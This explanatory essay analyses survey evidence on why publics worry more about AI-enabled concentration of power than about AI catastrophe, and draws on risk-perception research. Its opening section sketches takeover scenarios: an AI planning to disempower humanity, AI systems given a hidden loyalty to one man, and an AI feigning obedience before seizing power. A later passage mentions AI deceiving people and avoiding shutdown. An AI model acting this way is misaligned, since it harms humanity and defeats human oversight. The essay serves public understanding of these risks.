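# Why publics worry less about AI catastrophe than about concentrated power

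## The two risks and what it means to discount one

People worry about many possible harms from artificial intelligence (AI), including lost jobs and faked videos. Two of the gravest are catastrophe and concentrated power. *Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI, through failure, loss of control or misuse, kills or harms people on a very large scale, up to human extinction. *Concentrated-power risk* is the chance that AI gives a few companies, governments or people lasting control over everyone else. In some surveys, people are more worried about concentrated power than about catastrophe, but other surveys show no such difference. The question matters for lawmaking because rules against AI catastrophe guard against something that may not happen for years, or ever. They therefore need *durable support*, meaning public backing that survives fading news coverage, organised opposition and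 changes of government.

### What each risk looks like

A catastrophe could begin inside a single company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, describes one way this could happen. A company's AI system makes repeated breakthroughs in AI research. The safety team and the leadership come into conflict, but the leadership keeps using the system, and the executives come to trust it because its results are so good. The system takes over more of the work of improving AI, and its abilities grow very fast. It eventually becomes able to plan to disempower humanity, perhaps by first provoking a war between great powers, in pursuit of a goal that nobody has identified.

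One route to AI catastrophe is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the experts judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. The report also discusses a second route, misuse, which includes using AI to help develop biological or chemical weapons. A catastrophe by either route would be a *low-probability, high-severity failure*, meaning an event that people judge unlikely in any one year but that would do very great harm. People disagree about how unlikely an AI catastrophe is.

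Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario of concentrated power set in 2030. The US government gathers all frontier AI development into one project under a fictional director, Nathan Reeves. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then orders them to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later generation of AI. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect this loyalty. The military deploys drones and tanks that share it. When the President moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

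Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Machines that do those jobs and obey one person would remove that check, which is why Forethought thinks an AI-enabled coup could happen even in an established democracy. Power could also concentrate without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI makes growth faster than exponential, a country that starts slightly ahead will pull further ahead in relative terms, even if every country follows the same growth path. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between them would stay constant. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how power could shift to a company unintentionally, as governments come to depend on its AI for critical operations.

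The two risks overlap more than their names suggest. A group that seizes power with AI and cannot be removed has caused a catastrophe by most people's standards. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put worldwide "authoritarian lock-in" at the top level of their severity scale, alongside more than a million deaths. The risks also share causes. Companies or states racing for advantage have reason to release systems before they are safe. Competitive pressure can also lead people to hand important decisions to AI gradually, a pattern that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) classes as passive loss of control. A coup may even lead to an AI takeover, Forethought notes, if the usurper's AI only pretends to be obedient and later takes power for itself.

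*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean military coup of 1973 as the historical precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Humans carried out every part of that coup, but the difference may not matter much to an ordinary citizen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world, and citizens lose their influence whether a machine or Reeves ends up in charge. So a survey respondent who worries about "AI taking over" could have either risk in mind, and one who picks concentrated power has not necessarily dismissed catastrophe.

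### Three meanings of "discount"

In the sense most relevant to the surveys, people *discount* a risk when they express less concern about it than about another risk in the same survey. If 60% of a sample were very worried about concentrated power and 45% about catastrophe, that sample would be discounting catastrophe, whether or not it was right to do so.

Whether the public worries less than experts do is a separate question, and on at least one measure researchers seem less concerned. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 British government survey. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. A difference from experts also doesn't prove that the public is mistaken. The research review *High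 impact low probability events* points out that experts concentrate on estimates of fatalities, while laypeople also weigh controllability and threats to future generations.

In the most demanding sense, discounting a risk means worrying about it less than its probability times its harm would warrant. Risk managers use that product, and the international standard ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by it. For AI catastrophe, the inputs are too uncertain to settle much. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, and in one of them a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. Applying that death toll to the whole range gives an expected loss of 80,000 to 2.8 million lives. For concentrated power, the product can't be calculated, because there is no agreed figure for how many deaths a permanent dictatorship is equivalent to.

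The surveys and historical cases in the following sections mainly test whether people worry less about catastrophe than about concentrated power. That test doesn't require an expert benchmark, which helps because the existing one is poor.

### What two groups of experts answered

Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT, ran the most detailed expert comparison of AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants, from 37 countries, completed up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The list had 24 risks, and participants rated those in which they claimed expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years.

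Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards, these were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
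| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Power centralization is among the five, and its interval overlaps heavily with those for dangerous capabilities and weapons. The specialists did not clearly rank one of the two risks above the other. They were also pessimistic about reducing power centralization. When they assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, their estimate for it fell only to 11%, compared with 9% for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are also best placed to capture its benefits.

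A loss of $100 billion is enough to count toward these percentages, so they should not be read as chances of extinction. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some harms already exceeded that amount every year. Their definition of power centralization is also broad. It covers unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality as well as anything like a coup. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and each participant rated only their own areas. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do.

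A survey from University College London (UCL) gives a very different impression. In June and July 2024 O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities of disaster treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are, so they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand, assigning each up to three topics.

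Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Concentration of power came up hardly more often, at 3.9%. The most common concern was malicious use at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%.

It is hard to rank the two risks firmly from these answers, because the totals depend on how the topics are grouped. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, which means keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. For this reason Karanam, the survey's main coder, warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Adding the two topics gives up to 7.4% for fears about AI out of control. Grouping concentrated power just as broadly, by adding complaints about big technology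 companies (2.1%) and profit-driven development (3.2%), gives up to 9.2%. Both totals could be lower, because one answer could fall under several topics. Some respondents who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of mass killing.

The two studies also asked different questions of different people. The MIT-led team asked risk specialists how likely each item on a list was to end very badly. The UCL team asked AI researchers of all kinds to write one worry in a blank box. A researcher could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and still write "misinformation", because it is already happening. The 3% is therefore the share who put existential risk first, and is weak evidence of how many take it seriously. The two sets of answers are also separated by more than a year of rapid progress in AI. Anyone who wants to show that the public worries too little by expert standards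 has to choose which study to use as the standard, and that choice largely determines the result.

### Salience, dread, familiarity and trust

Whether respondents get a list or a blank box matters just as much in surveys of the public. Most of these surveys record *stated opinion*, the answer people give when asked. In a typical example, the American survey behind *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how worried they were about each of eight possible outcomes of AI. Stated opinion is different from *salience*, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people think about and vote on.

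The UCL survey shows how far the concerns people select from a list can differ from those they raise themselves. The use of data without consent was among the three harms the surveyed researchers ticked most often, but when they wrote in their own words, 4.0% mentioned privacy and 1.1% mentioned training data. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold but few vote on, so high stated concern about AI catastrophe would not by itself produce a law.

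Three explanations come up repeatedly for why people might worry more about one risk than the other. Two come from *psychometric research on risk*, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities so that researchers can find which qualities correlate with perceived risk. The best-known example is the work on nuclear power.

*Dread* is the group of qualities most closely associated with high perceived risk: the hazard is uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic and involuntary. An AI that escapes human control and kills millions closely fits that description, so dread predicts more worry about catastrophe than about concentrated power. A survey with the opposite result is evidence against this explanation, though perhaps not enough to refute it. *High impact low probability events* also lists an unfair split of risks and benefits among the features of dread, and people fear such a split from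 concentrated power.

*Familiarity* is how far a hazard is known, observable and already experienced. Researchers call the opposite "unknown risk" and find that new hazards with hidden or delayed effects tend to seem more threatening. This again suggests that people would worry more about catastrophe, since everyone has dealt with powerful companies and governments and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. But people may find it easy to set aside a disaster they have never seen, in which case familiarity would make them worry more about concentrated power.

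*Trust* is willingness to rely on those who create, manage or warn about a hazard. The less people trust technology companies and governments, the more they should fear either gaining lasting control. Distrust can raise or lower worry about catastrophe, depending on the reason for it. Someone who thinks AI companies are careless should worry more about an accident. Someone who thinks the same companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound impressive should worry less, and a person can easily believe both.

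## American surveys that rank the two risks differently

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an online poll of Americans from March of that year, found the widest gap between the two worries. Of those who answered, 74% were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, and 37% that it would end the human race. Seven months later, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found almost no gap. In that survey, 66% considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 65% said the same of concentration of power. Opinion shifted a little between the two surveys, but most of the difference probably comes from the different questions they asked.

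### Half as many people worried about extinction

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,132 adult US citizens between 5 and 7 March 2025. It recruits from a panel that people choose to join, then weights the answers by age, race, education, past vote and other traits so that the sample resembles the country. The margin of error was 4 points.

Respondents first saw a list of 15 harms and rated how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) resulting in the following". One item was "The concentration of power in technology companies". Two questions later, they rated their concern that "artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Both questions offered the same five answers:

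| | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 43% | 31% | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| End of the human race | 14% | 23% | 27% | 22% | 15% |

Nearly half the sample was not very concerned or not concerned at all about extinction, compared with 12% for concentrated power. About as many people chose "not sure" on one question as on the other, so uncertainty doesn't explain the gap.

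Americans weren't especially worried about powerful technology companies. Concentration of power ranked eleventh of the 15 harms, behind deepfakes (85%), lost privacy (83%) and even a decrease in face-to-face contact (76%). The lowest-ranked harm, the reinforcement of societal biases, still worried 64%, which is 27 points more than extinction did. Comparing extinction with almost any other harm on the list would therefore have shown a similar gap.

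YouGov has asked about extinction several times since:

| Dates | Sample | Concerned about power | Concerned about extinction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 74% | 37% | 37 points |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | not given | 43% | – |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 (technology in general) | 2,177 | 70% | 41% | 29 points |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 74% | 45% | 29 points |

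In its article on the June poll, YouGov (2025) reported a six-point rise in concern about extinction but gave no figure for concentrated power, so the gap for that month is unknown. That rise is only slightly larger than chance alone would often produce between two samples of this size. The eight-point rise from March 2025 to the following spring's poll, YouGov's *AI* (2026), is stronger evidence of a real change. Concern about concentrated power stayed at 74% over that period, so the gap narrowed entirely because more people worried about extinction. Concern about extinction rose further in September 2026.

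That trend looks less dramatic over a longer period. YouGov found 46% concerned about extinction in April 2023, shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI development. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, MarketingProfs reported. By spring 2026, concern had returned to roughly its level of three years earlier.

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), the survey in the third row, was about technology as a whole. Respondents rated their concern about "the effects of technology" on a random 15 of 25 subjects, including "Corporate power". The extinction question was the same as before except that "a technology" replaced AI. Extinction again worried fewer people (41%) than any subject on the list, but the difference from the lowest subject, dating (44%), was within the margin of error.

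### Equal reasons not to build superhuman AI

The survey that showed a tie comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from extreme, large-scale risks, and it campaigns for stricter rules on AI. The firm Bryson Gillette did the interviews between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching people by text message and through an online panel. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

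Before rating any risks, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, defined as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Examples included outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build such systems, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description ended with the views of proponents, who expect enormous benefits, and critics, who warn of extreme risks.

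Respondents then judged six risks as reasons. The scale ran from "Very good reason not to develop" through a neutral midpoint to "Very bad", with a "not sure" option. The percentages below combine "very good" and "somewhat good". Bryson Gillette also sorted people by how many questions they answered correctly about what AI can already do:

| Good reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High knowledge (24% of sample) | Moderate (61%) | Low (15%) |
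|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI that nobody can control any more | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Power concentrated in the hands of the technology's creators | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |

The two risks also tie among moderately informed and less informed respondents. Among the best informed, extinction leads by 4 points, but that group has only about 480 people, so the lead may be due to chance. The same respondents answered parallel questions about expert-level AI, which would match skilled human professionals. 64% said that systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways were a good reason to hold back, and 63% said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power.

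It is hard to judge from the table whether people fear AI more once they understand it, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous will tend to score better on the quiz, whatever else they know. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, and fewer than half of respondents got either of these right. People who described themselves as advanced or expert held views closer to those of the low scorers. But in the late-2024 YouGov poll that MarketingProfs covered, concern about extinction was higher among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, at 49% against 36% overall. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, finds that better-informed people are often more optimistic but worry more about certain risks. None of this suggests that people in YouGov's polls worry less about extinction than about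 concentrated power because they know too little about AI.

A bigger problem with the tie is that all six risks of superhuman AI scored between 61% and 66%, even the vague "transformation of human society and values". When a scale hardly separates the risks, equal scores for two of them are weak evidence that people mind them equally. Some respondents may also have misread the scale, which would blur real differences. Between 22% and 24% called each risk a bad reason, and a person who thinks extinction would be very bad could easily tick "very bad" by mistake.

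The Future of Life Institute itself cited YouGov's 74% and 37% as "similar findings". Both polls show that many people worry about each risk, but they differ sharply on how the two risks compare.

### How the same person can give both results

Both results could be true of the same public. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will ever wipe out humanity and a 90% chance that it will make a few companies far more powerful. She would hate either outcome.

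When YouGov asks how concerned she is, Maria takes it as a question about what she expects to happen. She is very concerned about the companies and not very concerned about extinction. When Bryson Gillette asks whether extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI, the low probability matters much less to her. She wouldn't board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, and she doesn't want humanity to take a similar risk. She answers that extinction is a very good reason, and gives the same answer for concentrated power. Her beliefs are the same in both surveys, but she rates the two risks very differently in the first and equally in the second.

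A population with enough people like Maria would reproduce the pattern in both polls. Suppose 37 out of 100 people worry about both risks however the question is asked, 37 are like Maria, and 26 worry about neither. YouGov would then find 74% concerned about power and 37% about extinction, which exactly matches its March 2025 results. On Bryson Gillette's question, the two risks would tie at 74%, higher than the tie at about 65% that it found.

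For this to work, Maria has to answer YouGov mainly by likelihood. If she multiplied probability by harm instead, a 1% chance of losing eight billion people would come to 80 million expected deaths, and she ought to be very concerned. There is some evidence that people do answer by likelihood. In April 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and for most of those with published figures, the share of people who thought a cause at least somewhat likely was close to the share who were concerned about it:

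| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% | 46% |
| Global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The exception is the act of God, perhaps because some of those who expect one look forward to it.

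The description of AI as superhuman could have had a similar effect. In March 2025, 60% of YouGov's respondents thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. The other 40% thought it unlikely or weren't sure. Someone who expects AI to remain an office tool has little reason to fear that it will kill everyone. Bryson Gillette's respondents didn't have to decide whether AI would surpass people, because they were asked about a technology that was superhuman by definition.

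These explanations fit the numbers, but nobody has tested them directly. A direct test would randomly split one sample in half and describe the same two risks to everyone in the same words. One half would rate their concern about each risk, and the other half would rate each risk as a reason not to build AI. The existing surveys also differ in sample, date, scale and preamble, and any of these may account for part of the change in ranking.

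### Sixteen concerns on one scale

A smaller study avoids some of these problems by putting both risks on the same list and defining each. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports the answers of 403 Americans whom the organisation Clearer Thinking recruited online in October 2025. They saw 16 concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned").

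Misinformation came first and scams second. The items closest to the two risks were spread down the ranking:

| Rank | Concern | Definition in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or powerful entities use AI for mass surveillance and suppression |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few people, companies or governments monopolise advanced AI |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | AI takes over more and more decisions, and humans lose agency |
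| 13 | Superintelligence | AI far surpasses humans and gains power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully |

Here again people worried more about what other people might do with AI than about AI itself, though how much more is uncertain. The top three concerns scored clearly higher than everything from fifth place down, so authoritarian control worried people more than superintelligence. It also worried them more than concentration of power, which suggests that the image of a surveillance state is more frightening than the abstract idea of monopoly. Below the top few, many neighbouring concerns had overlapping margins of error, and Travis M. describes them as a broad middle group. All of the 16 concerns except the suffering of AI systems averaged more than 2, the midpoint of the scale.

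The difference between fifth and thirteenth place here is much less striking than the difference between 74% and 37%. The wording probably helps explain why. The short definition of superintelligence describes a "hypothetical scenario" that is "potentially" harmful, and doesn't mention extinction. That is much milder than human extinction, and so closer in severity to the power items.

Respondents who rated one concern higher also tended to rate the others higher. The average correlation was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Some of this may only reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers. Still, respondents did not appear to split into one group afraid of companies and another afraid of machines.

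The study randomly assigned people to two groups to test whether detail makes them more worried. One group of 200 saw only a sentence defining each concern, while the other 203 people also read a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence included a billion coordinated AIs, each smarter than any human, and the possible end of all life on Earth. Average concern across the 16 items was 0.14 points higher in the group with full descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

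This counts somewhat against the idea that Bryson Gillette's description created the tie by frightening people. Travis M. goes further and concludes that more detail is unlikely to skew surveys of AI concern much, which seems too strong for a test of this size. Both groups had read at least a definition, so the experiment can't show what happens when people go from no description to some. An average over 16 concerns could also hide a larger effect on one of them. Detail might matter most for superintelligence, the least familiar of the four concerns in the table.

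### Order, wording and extreme outcomes

In its polls, YouGov asked about extinction separately, after a long grid of other harms that included concentrated power. People often give similar answers to every row of a grid, which may have raised reported concern about concentrated power and the other harms listed, but not about extinction. Respondents may also have compared extinction with the more ordinary harms they had just read about.

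YouGov tested part of this in 2023. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, asked about extinction after a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and one about an AI pause that quoted technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that these questions had primed people to worry. In a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov dropped the intelligence question and moved the pause question to the end. It first asked about humanity ending from any cause, then asked about AI alongside eight other causes and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI, so these answers seem fairly robust to the surrounding questions. But neither poll listed extinction with lost privacy and lost jobs, so the effect of the grid remains untested.

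In 2023, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing "the end of the human race on Earth," 20 points more than for AI. This suggests people can take human extinction seriously when they find the cause believable. It counts against another possible explanation for the lower AI figure, that the phrase is so extreme that most people won't admit to worrying about it.

People also seem to worry more when they can picture a specific cause. "A technology" includes both AI and nuclear weapons, so concern about any technology ending the human race should be at least as high as concern about either of them. But in early 2026 it was 41%, well below the 2023 figure for nuclear weapons and slightly below the figure for AI a month later. YouGov found the same pattern in 2023, when fewer people worried about human extinction in general (43%) than about extinction by AI. It attributed this to the *conjunction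 fallacy*, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the broader event that contains it.

Many more people express concern about AI catastrophe when the question is worded more mildly. On the same YouGov list as concentrated power, "a decline of human oversight in decision-making" worried more people than concentrated power did, at 79% in March 2025 and 80% in YouGov's poll the following spring. "The creation of harmful weapons" worried 70% and then 72%. These are early steps on the two routes to catastrophe, loss of control and misuse. People worry about them about as much as they worry about powerful technology companies, and their concern drops sharply only when the question asks about extinction.

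YouGov's power item covers a milder outcome than the extinction question. Respondents can worry about the concentration of power in technology companies just because they think Google and Meta are already too powerful. To match the extinction question, a pollster would have to ask about a few people using AI to gain permanent control over everyone else. None of these YouGov polls includes such an item, and the share of respondents who worry about that outcome might well be far below 74%. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, which compared fear of people with fear of machines, doesn't fill that gap either.

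A survey's answer options can affect its results as much as the wording of its question. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reported that 69% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans" in the summer of 2025, a month after YouGov found 43% concerned about extinction. Domination is a milder outcome than extinction, but the answer scales also differed. Verasight offered three degrees of concern ("somewhat", "very" and "extremely") and only one way to be unconcerned, while YouGov let slightly worried people choose "not very concerned", which counted as unconcerned. Only 41% of Verasight's respondents were very or extremely concerned.

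Mismatched wording can't fully explain YouGov's gap, however. Bryson Gillette's items were mismatched in the same way, with "potential extinction" on one side and a fairly mild description of concentrated power on the other, yet the two risks scored about the same. The results must also depend on whether people are asked how worried they are, how likely something is or what would justify stopping.

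Concern about extinction looks much smaller when the question changes again and voters have to name their top issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Two months earlier, YouGov had found 45% concerned about extinction. The headline's "don't care" is harsher than the evidence, since a person can care about a danger and still put the cost of living first. But the 6% comes closer to measuring how prominent the issue is in voters' minds than YouGov's 45%, which is stated opinion.

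### Surveys outside the United States

The closest comparison is *UK Compass*, for which the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, with YouGov collecting the data. Respondents rated how concerned they were about 14 risks of AI and how likely they thought each one was. They found some threats alarming but distant, including biological weapons and AI's role in nuclear control, but they both feared and expected the loss of privacy. At least a third were extremely concerned about nuclear risk.

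This complicates the story about Maria. Some distant threats clearly alarm people in Britain, which would not happen if everyone's concern simply followed likelihood. One difference is that biological and nuclear weapons are familiar and easy to picture, whereas respondents have to imagine how AI would end the human race.

On power, the British survey asked who would benefit most from AI, and 68% chose the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% chose the working or middle class. In a later British poll reported by Euronews (2026), two-thirds expected the gains to go mainly to wealthy investors and corporations, and 7% expected a fair distribution. These beliefs about who will gain financially make a fear of concentrated power more likely, but someone can expect billionaires to profit from AI without expecting them to gain lasting control of the country. Comparing answers about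 who will benefit with ratings of concern about bioweapons also can't show which risk worries people more.

International polling shows that people outside the United States also fear losing control to AI. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) listed job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors among respondents' most common concerns, and many described AI "taking control" in their own words. The published account includes no figure for concern about concentrated power.

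The American gap may not hold in other countries, because attitudes to AI vary widely between them. In the Public First poll, the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society and Nigeria the most optimistic, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asians as consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. People who trust their government that much might worry less about concentrated power than Americans do, which would narrow the gap. Testing that would require asking about both risks in comparable words in several countries, and none of these international findings offers such a comparison.

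## Nuclear power and the puzzle of dread

The YouGov polls found more Americans worried about the power of technology companies than about extinction from AI. A psychologist who studies risk would probably have expected the reverse, because of studies of dread that began in the 1970s. The best-known result of those studies concerns nuclear power.

### How nine ratings become two factors

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Other participants rated benefits in the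 same way.

Everyone then rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. For example, they rated whether a risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel gut-level dread.

The researchers averaged the answers to get nine ratings for each of the 30 hazards. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. Risks that people take voluntarily, for instance, also tended to seem well understood and controllable. *Factor analysis* uses this overlap to replace many scales with a few weighted combinations of them, called factors. The first factor captures as much as possible of the difference between hazards. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as possible of what remains. A scale's *loading* on a factor is its correlation with that factor, so a loading near 0 means that the two are unrelated and a loading near 1 means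 that they are almost the same.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. These are the loadings from both studies:

| Quality of the risk | Factor 1, 1978 | Factor 2, 1978 | Factor 1, 2013 | Factor 2, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
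| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The two factors together account for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013. Researchers call the first *unknown risk* and the second *dread risk*. The 2013 figures fit those names well. The 1978 figures fit less well, because fatality dominated the second factor and gut-level dread loaded about equally on both.

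The now-standard version comes from later studies with longer lists. The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) mapped 81 hazards using 18 qualities, and its version of dread includes lack of control. Slovic also found that the more dread a hazard evokes, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. If AI catastrophe worked the same way, dread would help build support for rules to prevent it.

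The dread factor has held up better than unknown risk. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks on the same nine scales. The strongest factor resembled dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second factor explained hardly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and didn't match unknown risk well. The researchers conclude that a two-factor model may be too simple for so many risks.

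### Why nuclear power came first

*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared the League members with three other groups. League members and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items. Members of a club for business and professional people ranked it eighth. Experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th, though there were only 15 of them.

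The experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that risk seemed to mean little else to them. The other groups' ratings followed deaths only moderately. The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an ordinary year, so the weaker match didn't come from a belief that it killed many people every year.

Respondents were worried about an extraordinary year. The researchers asked how many times more people would die from each hazard if the next year were disastrous. For example, someone who expected 20 nuclear deaths in an ordinary year and 1,000 times as many in a disastrous one was expecting 20,000. Almost 40% of respondents' answers implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25% implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment from the 1970s, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not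 counting later cancers. It put the chance of such an accident at about one in two million per year, assuming 100 reactors.

Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality, including how involuntary and how lethal its risks were. X-rays also involve radiation, but respondents considered them more voluntary, more familiar and less catastrophic, and dreaded them less. Radiation alone therefore does not explain the fear of nuclear power. For League members and students, ratings of dread and lethality, together with their estimates of deaths in ordinary and disastrous years, predicted perceived risk almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' judgements of risk.

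This doesn't show that the experts were right. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out that some hazards, including nuclear power and recombinant DNA research, were too new for experts to assess from accident statistics. Those experts had to rely on theory, as experts assessing AI catastrophe do now.

### Three Mile Island as a warning sign

The League members gave their ratings before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the plant stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Very little radiation got out, nobody died in the accident, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer.

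Slovic argued in *Perception of risk* that the accident was more costly for society than any before it in American history. It devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter and more expensive regulation, strengthened opposition to nuclear power, and caused reactors elsewhere in the world to run less.

Slovic's explanation is that people treat some accidents as signals that worse may be coming. A train crash that kills 50 people barely changes what they expect next year, because everyone already knows that trains sometimes crash. A small accident in a technology that people don't understand well can change their expectations a great deal.

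This reaction can be sensible. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the engineers are right and a serious accident will happen only once in 10,000 years, but sees a 10% chance that they are badly wrong and accidents will happen once every 20 years. Then an accident happens in the first year. It was 500 times more likely if the engineers were wrong, so this person should now be about 98% sure that they were. Their estimate of the chance of an accident in a given year rises almost tenfold, from 0.5% to 4.9%, even though nobody has died.

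An AI failure with few victims could have the same effect if it convinced people that developers didn't understand their own systems. But many AI failures wouldn't do this, because they show people nothing new. People already know that chatbots make things up, so another invented legal case is more like the train crash than Three Mile Island.

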